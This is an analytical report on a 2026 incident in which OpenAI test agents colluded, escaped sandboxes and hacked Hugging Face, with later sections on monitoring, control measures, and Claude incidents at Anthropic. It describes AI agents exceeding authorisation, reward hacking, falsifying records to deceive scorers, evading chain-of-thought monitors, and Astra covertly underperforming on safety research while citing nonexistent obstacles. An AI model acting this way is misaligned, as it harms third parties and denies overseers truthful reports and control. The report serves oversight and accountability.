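When Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, it didn't name a culprit. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.

On July 19 OpenAI's security tools flagged unusual activity in accounts connected with the software service. The agents had already turned to OpenAI's own research systems, and that day they gained full control of a computer cluster there. Staff stopped the ExploitGym runs but saw no connection with Hugging Face until July 20, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already revoked two of them while dealing with the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this his favourite detail. Hugging Face had also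 found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on July 21.

OpenAI therefore learned of its part in the attack on Hugging Face a week after the attack ended, and only because the agents had gone on to attack OpenAI. If they had stopped on July 13, OpenAI might not have noticed, though Hugging Face might still have worked out OpenAI's involvement from the server's name.

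### The monitors that weren't running

OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors covered none of these tests, so the monitors' accuracy made no difference. The agents' reasoning was explicit. One agent wrote "We've found other agents!" when it discovered the message board. Others noted that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, then attacked it.

OpenAI concluded that the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. The new message board appeared about 60 hours before the agents first got data out of a Hugging Face server, so there was time for such a warning. But OpenAI had tuned that system after the incident to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved. A fairer test would use the monitor as it stood on July 7, or the newer one on events that weren't used to tune it. The escape in September, which OpenAI's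 monitors flagged within 15 minutes, is some evidence of how the newer one performs on such events. OpenAI also gave no false-alarm rate, which matters because a monitor that paged someone about every strange transcript would have caught this incident too.

Even paging someone promptly might not have been enough. On June 27 the alert worked and people investigated it, but the test continued. The strongest reason to expect a different result from chain-of-thought monitoring is that its alert would have included the agent's written plan to use a stranger's credentials on another company's website. That is much harder to dismiss than a network scan, which is easy to explain away during a hacking test.

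OpenAI had a reason to turn off safeguards that block hacking, because they would have spoiled tests of hacking ability. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that reads the agents' reasoning and alerts a person, which wouldn't interfere with the tests. WIRED noted that OpenAI was much less clear about why monitoring was missing than about why it had disabled the other safeguards.

Concerns about money and time may have kept OpenAI from acting on a warning before the incident. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times report about two employees who had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added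 no new security measures.

The Times had seen the emails, although its sources were anonymous. If the report is right, these executives knew about the gap in monitoring and could have closed it, whereas the people who saw the warning signs in May and June seem to have lacked authority. The executives apparently decided that the delay wasn't worth it. The emails don't show that anyone expected agents to cooperate or attack another company, so the executives may have thought they were accepting a much smaller risk.

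### OpenAI's explanation

On August 26 OpenAI published its 37-page technical report and a shorter summary. It identified four kinds of misaligned behaviour behind the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible and in some cases were, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on each other's goals.

The evidence comes mainly from a review of millions of records of earlier training and tests. OpenAI found that in one training run that contributed to the research model, agents tried to probe the surrounding systems more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour. In one task, an agent got hold of a program it was supposed to recreate, copied it and received a high score. OpenAI also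 trains its models to work in teams using an official tool, and it thinks the habit of teamwork carried over to agents that didn't have the tool.

These findings make it likely that the problem began in training, well before the July tests, but they don't show that training made the break-in inevitable. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, a model's tendency to attack systems outside its task could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, neither of which the July agents had. That result is useful, but it comes from OpenAI's own experiments on behaviour it had already studied closely.

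OpenAI explained much less about its staff's decisions. It was still reviewing how it responds to signs of misalignment, and it kept that review separate from the technical report. In the summary, OpenAI wrote that some of the early warnings "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report it wrote "could have". By writing "should have", OpenAI accepted that staff had enough information to act on, not only that an earlier response was possible. The difference may be accidental, or it may reflect legal caution, since attorneys general from 15 states had already asked the company to preserve evidence.

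OpenAI and the state of California disagree about whether anyone could have foreseen the attack. OpenAI described it as the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". California later sued, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had got out. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

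OpenAI is right that it couldn't have known about the specific software flaws, several of which were previously unknown. But before testing resumed on July 7, its staff had seen agents leave each other messages, reach the internet without permission and take over a server. Anyone who knew all of this could have expected the agents to try such things again. The people who restarted the tests apparently didn't know all of it, and a company is responsible for getting that kind of information to them.

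### The outside investigation

OpenAI also let three outsiders examine the incident: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They first agreed to a two-day visit at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August after they raised problems with the data, and they spent six days there in total.

The return visits greatly improved the evidence. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the end they had about 1,300, including those of nearly every agent that had used the main message board. To check how complete the collection was, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers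 in some depth.

Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents were trying to learn how the scorer worked. This corrected the simplest version of OpenAI's story, in which the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part, although they recognised that it was outside their task and unethical. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had falsified some of the record, apparently as small experiments in deceiving the scorer. The investigators found no large-scale falsification but couldn't rule it out.

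The investigators worked under restrictive terms. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together. OpenAI requested the one on whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed. The official period ran from June 26 to July 13, but almost all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gave the period as July 7 to 13. The investigators couldn't experiment on the main model, which OpenAI said it had also locked away from its own researchers.

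They also agreed not to assess how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company had handled the incident. These limits excluded all the missed warnings. The sighting in late May came before the agreed period, and the decisions of June 27 and July 5 fell within it but concerned OpenAI's own conduct. The public therefore knows about those decisions only from OpenAI and journalists.

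OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in their private version, and removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. The investigators could describe the terms of the investigation, and they stated that they had marked any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

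METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free model use because three people couldn't read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. It made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it didn't make clear that an agent's change to Hugging Face's code was malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

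In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026), Jackson and Ford called the new details scary and the limits of the investigation "terrifying". The limits on the questions are probably a bigger problem than the redactions, because the investigators could mark an important redaction in the text but could not report on decisions they had agreed not to examine.

METR also faces a less visible pressure to avoid offending companies, because it depends on them for access. Wijk and colleagues were unusually open about this, writing that they had been conscious of the need for good working relationships and of the risk that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. These concerns affected some judgement calls in drafting, but they stood by their conclusions. They also said OpenAI had set "an excellent precedent" by bringing them in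 during its own investigation, answering their questions and giving them more data on request.

It was better than having only OpenAI's account, and the findings were unflattering to the company. But companies don't have to follow the precedent, and OpenAI can decide whom to invite next time and what they may ask. Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn had helped investigate the break-in. NPR reported that one of them, Mikita Balesni, feared OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI says it remains committed to working with outside evaluators.

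## What OpenAI changed afterwards, what it cost and whether it lasted

By July 20, the day after the alert, OpenAI staff had blocked new ExploitGym runs and shut down the service that supplied sandboxes for training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The company also stopped its leading models from working on any research job that could run code or use tools with a possible route to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could resume. It gave safety and alignment jobs the first places in the new, more secure systems.

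### Before and after

OpenAI announced most of the longer-lasting changes in August, and added the alignment check when it released Astra in September.

| Practice | Before the incident | Afterwards | New or extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL training on models meant for release | No earlier pause over safety | Two-week pause | New, temporary |
| Largest planned RL run | Due to go ahead | On hold until August 28 | New, temporary |
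| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Employees' coding agents and many leading RL runs | All RL training and tests with tools, for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or more so | Extended |
| Response to the most serious alerts | Unclear who could stop a run | Staff expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | New |
| Isolation | Sandboxes that relied on a shared software service | Virtual machines, with separate network barriers around the sandbox and the whole cluster | Extended and largely rebuilt |
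| Alignment checks before internal use | Evaluations before deployment | For Astra, an evaluation that can block internal use | New power to block, based partly on existing tests |
| Preparedness Framework | 2025 version | Rewrite under way | Revision |

Monitoring is the clearest case of a company extending something it already had. *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (Help Net Security, June 2026) reported that OpenAI was monitoring about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with a review arriving about 30 minutes after each session. The company therefore had a working tool and people who knew how to run it. After the incident, it took about a month to make the tool compulsory for tests as well. It also added new parts, such as detectors that check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text.

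Under the 30-minute rule, someone who wants to continue a run after an alert has to show that the alert is false. Before the rule, on June 27, anyone hoping to stop the ExploitGym run would have had to persuade colleagues that it was dangerous. The earlier confusion extended beyond OpenAI. Researchers at Oxford and SaferAI looked through the public documents of three frontier developers and found no named person or team with the power to pause or restrict a model. Help Net Security described their study nine days before OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping the run.

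OpenAI also began rewarding its models in training for reporting that a task is broken or for stopping safely, and it built exercises that teach them to distrust instructions from unknown agents. Both changes respond directly to what the agents did in July, but OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that many of its alignment methods were in development well before the incident. Under the heading "Changes made", the company listed several things it was still building, including a tool for stopping tests across the company and a scale for deciding which model behaviours staff must report.

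### What the changes cost

OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model to produce output, which happens in tests and also in RL, where a model has to attempt each task before a grader can score it. Monitored inference is only part of OpenAI's total compute, so monitoring uses less than 20% of the total. If the company had 100 units of compute and used 30 for inference that it monitored, monitoring would use 6 more units, or 6% of the total.

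The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* pointed out that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of its compute it monitors, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation with real numbers. The figure also varies a lot between kinds of work, and it leaves out the people who answer the alerts. In August, a spokesperson said that customers wouldn't pay for the monitoring because it was for internal research. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to customers' use of Astra, but it hasn't given a figure for that.

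The 20% overhead may fall. Anthropic's first classifiers raised the cost of running its model by a similar share, and its engineers cut that to about 1% in roughly a year. However, checking everything an agent does over several hours is harder than screening a conversation.

Outside experts separately estimated that OpenAI used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing power to investigate the break-in. They spoke to Fortune in early August, when the investigation had weeks left to run, so the estimate could be too low. It also excludes staff time, outside advisers, delayed training and the new safeguards. For OpenAI this is a small sum. By mid-August, the tenth of its researchers who used AI most were each using more than $7,000 worth a day at list prices. At that rate, a hundred people would use $15 million worth in about three weeks.

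OpenAI also published figures on how it reassigned its GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. On August 7 it found that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity and moved the model into more secure systems. In the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase equalled about 85% of the decrease.

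These percentages imply that Astra-class models had started with about a quarter of the GPUs in the analysis. Of every 100 GPUs, the number used by Astra-class models fell from about 25 to 10, and the number used by other models rose from about 75 to 87. The restriction slowed Astra considerably, but the work OpenAI analysed lost only two or three GPUs in every 100, so very little hardware was left idle.

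The restriction was meant to keep a dangerous model out of insecure systems, and moving the GPUs to weaker models is compatible with that. The Next Web's view that the move shows how little a safety restriction achieves therefore seems too harsh. But because the GPUs were still used, OpenAI lost less than the 59% suggests. Its loss was the difference in value between the Astra work it postponed and the work it did instead, which a count of GPUs can't measure.

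Delay was probably the largest cost, though OpenAI hasn't given a figure for it. The company held back its biggest run while Anthropic, its closest competitor, carried on. Anthropic had just published a 186-page risk report and argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI didn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030.

### How much the incident explains

When OpenAI announced the changes on August 18, it told reporters that they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Eight days later, it wrote that it was strengthening its safeguards "in response to this incident and, separately," because of Astra's capabilities. Astra was a real second cause, although a company facing legal questions also has some reason to avoid describing new safeguards as repairs.

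Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that OpenAI would delay Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. *OpenAI tightens controls*, an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website, quoted the company's explanation that it "cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". The Preparedness Framework's rules for Critical models apply during development, so OpenAI would have had to give Astra extra protection that summer even if the agents had never left their sandboxes.

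OpenAI shut down the sandbox service and blocked the ExploitGym runs 18 days before the Astra result, so the incident explains those steps. It probably explains most of the two-week training pause too. OpenAI hasn't given exact dates for the pause, but if it began with the shutdown on July 20, it ended around August 3, before the Astra result. However, the company might have had earlier hints about Astra, and in August it gave both the incident and the Astra result as reasons for slowing down.

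Astra better explains the changes OpenAI made from August 7 on. That day, OpenAI added a rule requiring monitoring whenever Astra used tools, not only in training and tests. The strictest isolation also applied first to Astra and to models built for cybersecurity. Astra is probably also the better explanation for the rewrite of the Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, most of the document dates from 2023, when its highest thresholds were still hypothetical, and models were now reaching them.

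The best evidence that the incident mattered on its own is the monitoring rule for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol wasn't Critical, and OpenAI had already released it, so nothing about Astra required the company to start monitoring tests of Sol. But Sol had taken part in the break-in, and the research model that led the attack was of similar size. Executives had reportedly put the speed of tests ahead of monitoring them, but by late August they had accepted the monitoring, the compute it used and a delay to their largest run. In Shlegeris's model, this counts as an increase in OpenAI's safety budget.

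Other work at OpenAI was already leading to more monitoring. On July 20, the day it connected its agents to Hugging Face, OpenAI published its account of the long-running model whose internal use it had paused. By then, a monitor followed that model's work from start to finish. OpenAI would therefore have expanded monitoring somewhat anyway, though perhaps more slowly and with tests among the last things covered. The hold on the largest run is harder to attribute to either cause, because the run was for future versions of Astra and OpenAI wanted to fix the systems that had failed in July before starting it.

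### Four weeks from warning to release

In August, Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom told Axios that OpenAI's effort looked genuine. He thought whether it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify, both of which became important almost immediately.

OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. On September 1, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first Critical model. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, it broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the computer running it. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after first raising the possibility that it was Critical.

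This didn't break the framework, which allows a company to go ahead once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI judged that its safeguards did, and initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers. But the case shows that a Critical rating can mean a delay of only weeks.

OpenAI had some good evidence for its decision. It turned the hardest ExploitGym tasks into a test with decoys, which a model could reach only by attacking systems outside its task. When both models ran without the safeguards that customers' models have, Sol went after the decoys in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also set off about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol did.

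*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questioned the decoy result because Astra may have recognised the test and could have been faking good behaviour. The worry is reasonable, since Astra could often tell when someone was testing it. The result still has some value because Sol failed the same test badly, but Astra's score of zero is weaker evidence because it may have known what the testers wanted.

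The monitoring results were more concerning. In its safety overview, OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. According to Transformer, OpenAI wrote in the system card that if Astra tried to do this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". But in most of these tests, people had asked the model to hide something, and OpenAI found no sign of secret codes in its reasoning.

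OpenAI had therefore extended monitoring to far more of its work just as its models were becoming harder to monitor. Wider coverage can make up for much of that difficulty. The imaginary company, which caught 36% of bad events at 40% coverage, would catch more at full coverage with any detection rate above 36%. OpenAI's monitors may well exceed that rate for agents that state their plans openly, as the July agents did, but could fall far below it for a model that is trying to hide.

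Three days after the release, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He thought monitoring was getting harder partly because models were learning to control their own reasoning and could do more of it without writing it down.

### A second halt and a shelved model

The new rules were first seriously tested on September 20, when a model in training escaped through the misconfigured network service. It used its internet access to contact an outside chatbot, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. IT之家 reported that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

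In September, OpenAI responded to a smaller breach by stopping its most important research for a week and a half, whereas on June 27 staff had let the test continue. The pause is better evidence of lasting change than anything the company did in August, because it came after Astra's release, when the July break-in was no longer new. The breach also showed that the containment still had holes. On August 18 OpenAI had described network controls meant to keep any single failure from opening a route to the internet, but about a month later one configuration mistake opened one.

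OpenAI then dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, Reuters reported on September 28 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

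Holding back a finished model costs more than postponing an experiment, because the company has already paid for the training. OpenAI also made this decision because of the model's alignment, whereas the August delay had been about hacking ability. The loss was limited, though, because OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra and released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Customers probably waited about a month longer than planned. Outsiders would need both models' scores on the same tests to know whether OpenAI had fixed the problem or accepted a different result.

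### Poor work on safety research

On November 4 OpenAI published a study of a problem its monitors had mostly missed. Astra was doing worse work on safety research without telling the people who had asked for it. OpenAI researchers first noticed this on August 20, two weeks before the release, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. The model added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project, on sabotage by models, made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

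To measure the effect, OpenAI wrote pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. Sol showed almost no difference between the two.

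The gap shrank only to 5 percentage points when the researchers excluded open refusals, and to 4.7 points when they also excluded cases where Astra explicitly decided in its reasoning to withhold help. It fell to 0.75 points only after they excluded every case in which the reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. A monitor that checks for a stated plan to deceive would therefore miss most of the lost work, although the reasoning often contained a passing doubt.

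OpenAI's simplest explanation is that Astra is too cautious. A lot of safety research, such as training a model to evade a monitor, looks bad on the surface, and telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was strategically obstructing safety work, but it couldn't rule out motives that never appeared in the model's reasoning. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* includes a reply from the researcher Neel Nanda, who objected to a benign reading because an aligned model would just say that it didn't want to help.

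The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. In some tests, one of the graders used in that training scored a model higher for underperforming without saying so than for openly refusing or completing the task, but OpenAI couldn't establish that this caused the increase. In August, OpenAI had promised to train its models to be more honest about their actions and limitations. The study isn't a fair test of that promise, because employees were already using Astra when OpenAI made it.

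In employees' everyday use, Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without saying so in 0.25% of safety requests, compared with 0.11% of capability requests. The true rate of withholding is probably higher, since most of the gap in the experiment appeared without any such decision. Even a low rate matters to a company that wants AI to do much of its safety research, because a researcher may discard a good method that failed only because the model didn't try.

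OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, and it is developing new evaluations and monitors for the problem. But the expanded monitoring didn't flag most of these sessions as misaligned. People noticed that something was wrong because their projects weren't making progress.

### GPT-6.2 and the November rules

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra around the time it published *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18. The new model was again rated Critical in cybersecurity. It was also the first model OpenAI released with a High rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. Mowshowitz reviewed the system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and praised the company for admitting this.

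The card's other results are mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. It was also harder to test and monitor, because it showed more awareness of evaluations and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. OpenAI found that the model had become easier to trick into giving dangerous answers, and adjusted the model's refusals to compensate.

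Mowshowitz argued that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because a more capable model can do more damage with the same faults and is better at passing tests. The point about damage is hard to dispute. He also saw no sign of a plan to stop the decline in monitoring, though he accepted that monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions could still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape.

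In October, OpenAI therefore gave up a model that fell below its own standard, and the standard didn't require the next model to be easier to monitor. That standard may be sensible if alignment is improving fast enough, but the flat scores from September to November don't suggest that it is.

### Promises kept, changed and hard to check

The main commitments from August had fared as follows by early December.

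| Commitment | What followed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the largest RL run until safeguards were ready | Run restarted on August 28 | Kept, by OpenAI's own judgement |
| Build a tool to stop tests across the company | Control Room, announced on November 9 | Kept |
| Restrict internet access from research systems | One breach in September, then no live internet for frontier training | Changed, became stricter |
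| Rewrite the Preparedness Framework | November models still rated on the High and Critical scale | Apparently unfinished |
| Monitor all RL training and tests with tools | OpenAI reported full coverage in October | Coverage impossible to check |
| Pause serious cases within 30 minutes unless the alert is false | September halt, but no figures on other alerts | Mostly impossible to check |
| Move staff to security, safety and alignment | No figures on how many moved or for how long | Impossible to check |

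Control Room is the most substantial addition since August. Every research job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the models checks that number before producing any output. If a researcher or a monitor orders a stop, the software refuses further requests, cutting the job off from the model within 35 seconds. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explained that OpenAI put the control in that software because all the jobs depend on the same few systems to run the models. Research teams constantly write and change their own code, so a safeguard there could easily disappear.

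Every job that uses a model as an agent must also have an approved safety case, a written argument that the job is safe enough to run. If Control Room breaks down, leading models stop producing output for research until it recovers. This arrangement comes close to an enforceable rule, since a team that forgets to register its job can't use the model. It also removes the weakness in the hypothetical trial described earlier, where an old configuration file was enough to switch off a monitor.

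How well the rule works now depends on who approves the safety cases and how often they reject them. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* noted that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how often Control Room has stopped a job, how many of those stops were false alarms, or any independent test of the system. The 35 seconds are also only the last part of the delay, since in July it took hours and days to notice the problem and decide what to do.

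The September breach probably led OpenAI to tighten its rule on internet access. In August the company still allowed some research jobs to fetch live web pages, case by case. When it resumed training its strongest models on October 1, it cut them off from the internet, and in November it described training without live access as the responsible approach for all frontier models.

The November post describes monitoring "across most internal and external deployment settings", including every internal deployment that uses tools. That is consistent with the August rule, which covered only work with tools, but falls short of the "universal monitoring" that OpenAI advertised for Astra. An auditor could settle most of the open questions with a complete list of jobs from Control Room and a random sample of alerts, with the times when each alert arrived and when somebody acted on it.

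OpenAI has moved from making promises about its own conduct to proposing rules for the industry. In September, Lehane (2026), its head of global affairs, repeated in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would slow or stop work it couldn't make safe. He also called for mandatory national rules and wrote that OpenAI was developing a system for reporting serious misalignment incidents.

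On December 1 OpenAI proposed that all leading developers prove they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. It cited its September halt as evidence that it would accept a competitive loss for safety, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму* (2026). A developer would first have to prove that people can monitor its models well enough. OpenAI's own tests suggest that monitoring is getting harder with each new Astra, so a strict version of the rule could stop OpenAI before it stopped some competitors.

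## Which AI incidents changed company practice, and which did not

After the July break-in, OpenAI stopped tests, delayed training and required monitoring for much more of its work. Few earlier AI incidents, if any, had led a company to do as much, although some had caused more harm. The seven incidents in this table range from a chatbot that threatened its users to the theft of hundreds of millions of government records.

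| Incident | Harm | Who disclosed it | Change in practice | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's "Sydney", February 2023 | Threats and declarations of love to users | Users and journalists | Microsoft capped the length of conversations | 10 days after launch |
| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | Praise for bad or dangerous ideas | Users | OpenAI withdrew the update and promised new tests | Withdrawal began after 3 days |
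| Grok's political outbursts, May and July 2025 | Conspiracy claims, then praise for Hitler | Users of X | xAI promised reviews and constant monitoring | Within days, but Grok failed again in 8 weeks |
| Suicides of chatbot users, 2024–25 | Deaths | Families, through lawsuits | OpenAI added parental controls; Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s | About 1 month and 13 months after the first suits |
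| State-linked hacking with Claude, disclosed November 2025 | Espionage | Anthropic | Anthropic banned accounts and improved detection | Before it disclosed the campaign |
| Breach of Mexican agencies, December 2025 to February 2026 | Theft of hundreds of millions of records | Security firms | Anthropic banned accounts; no wider change is known | Around the time the breach became public |
| Claude Mythos Preview leaving its sandbox, April 2026 | None known | Anthropic | Anthropic began using models to look for holes in its sandboxes | The same spring |

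Companies moved fastest when a single decision could remove the problem. Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine on February 7, 2023. In long conversations it sometimes called itself Sydney, and it told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, to leave his wife. The day after Roose's article appeared, Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges, because the strange behaviour mostly occurred late in long conversations. It began relaxing the limit four days later.

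OpenAI's rollback changed company practice a little more. The company updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and users soon posted examples of it praising terrible ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It then admitted that some of its testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, and that it had released the update anyway because other tests looked good. It promised to test for flattery in future and to let such problems block a launch, which would affect every later release.

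xAI made promises too. In May 2025 its chatbot, Grok, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations on X. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. It said it would publish the instructions, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock. In July, after another change to its instructions, Grok praised Hitler for hours. The May measures either weren't working or didn't cover changes that xAI itself had approved.

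The suicide cases took much longer to change company practice. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The company announced some safety features at once, but it didn't bar under-18s from open-ended conversations until November 2025. The parents of Adam Raine, who died in April 2025 at age 16, sued OpenAI that August, and OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month later. In both cases the changes followed a lawsuit, though the companies may not have known of the deaths before the families came forward.

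### When people misuse a model

The two hacking campaigns did more damage than the embarrassing chatbots but led to less visible change. In the first, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to automate 80–90% of an espionage campaign, according to the AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems*. Anthropic's disclosure made front pages. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay on why people ignored the incidents before July 2026, criticizes Washington for responding with nothing bigger than a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing.

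In the second campaign, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and election authorities. The models did about three-quarters of the work. The stolen records included those of domestic violence victims. Dragos, a security firm, later found that Claude had also identified a large water utility's control systems as a target, though the attacker hadn't set out to attack them. The essay calls this breach the biggest warning shot up to that time and probably Anthropic's largest misuse incident.

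Anthropic regularly bans accounts and adjusts its filters to counter misuse, so some unannounced improvements probably followed these campaigns. But a company can also treat such an attack as the work of one criminal, in which case banning that person seems sufficient.

A researcher put Claude Mythos Preview in a restricted sandbox and instructed it to try to get out. The model escaped, reached the internet, emailed the researcher and published details of what it had done, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). Nobody had asked it to publish the details. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the policy research institute IAPS, adds that the model didn't go on to hack anyone else.

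Anthropic hardened its systems substantially that spring, in a company-wide effort that its security team began directing in early April. It set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights, among other changes. Anthropic said it did this because Mythos was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, the company's own use of agents had grown, and it was building new infrastructure quickly. It didn't single out the escape. The model's ability to break out of a sandbox on request must have strengthened the case for these changes, but Anthropic seems to have been responding more to what the model could do than to one event.

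### Anthropic searches its own records

The July incident also changed practice at Anthropic. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, and on July 23 Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own hacking tests for cases where Claude had reached the internet. It found some and stopped all such tests the same day. By July 24 it had identified break-ins at three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported them on July 30, after a review of 141,006 test runs.

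All three incidents involved tests run with Irregular, an outside company. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, Claude did have access, and it attacked real systems, believing they were part of the exercise.

The most serious case involved Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional company in the exercise shared its name with a real one, and in four runs the model broke into the real company, obtaining credentials and access to several hundred rows of data. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but did not stop for that reason in any of them. In the second case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. The model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then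 persuaded itself that the setting was fake, partly because the computers' clocks said 2026. The third model, an internal one, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

The two victims Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic says it began its review in response to OpenAI's disclosure, without which the break-ins might have stayed unknown for a long time. Anthropic's preparation also mattered, because it had kept the transcripts and could search them quickly.

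The repairs took about a month. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks. It built a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to break out before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked every outside organisation that tests unreleased models with weakened safeguards to commit to new rules. Testers should check that a sandbox is sealed before each evaluation and confirm that the task is solvable, since agents often look for a workaround when it isn't. They should also write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), because a statement such as "You do not have internet access" may be false.

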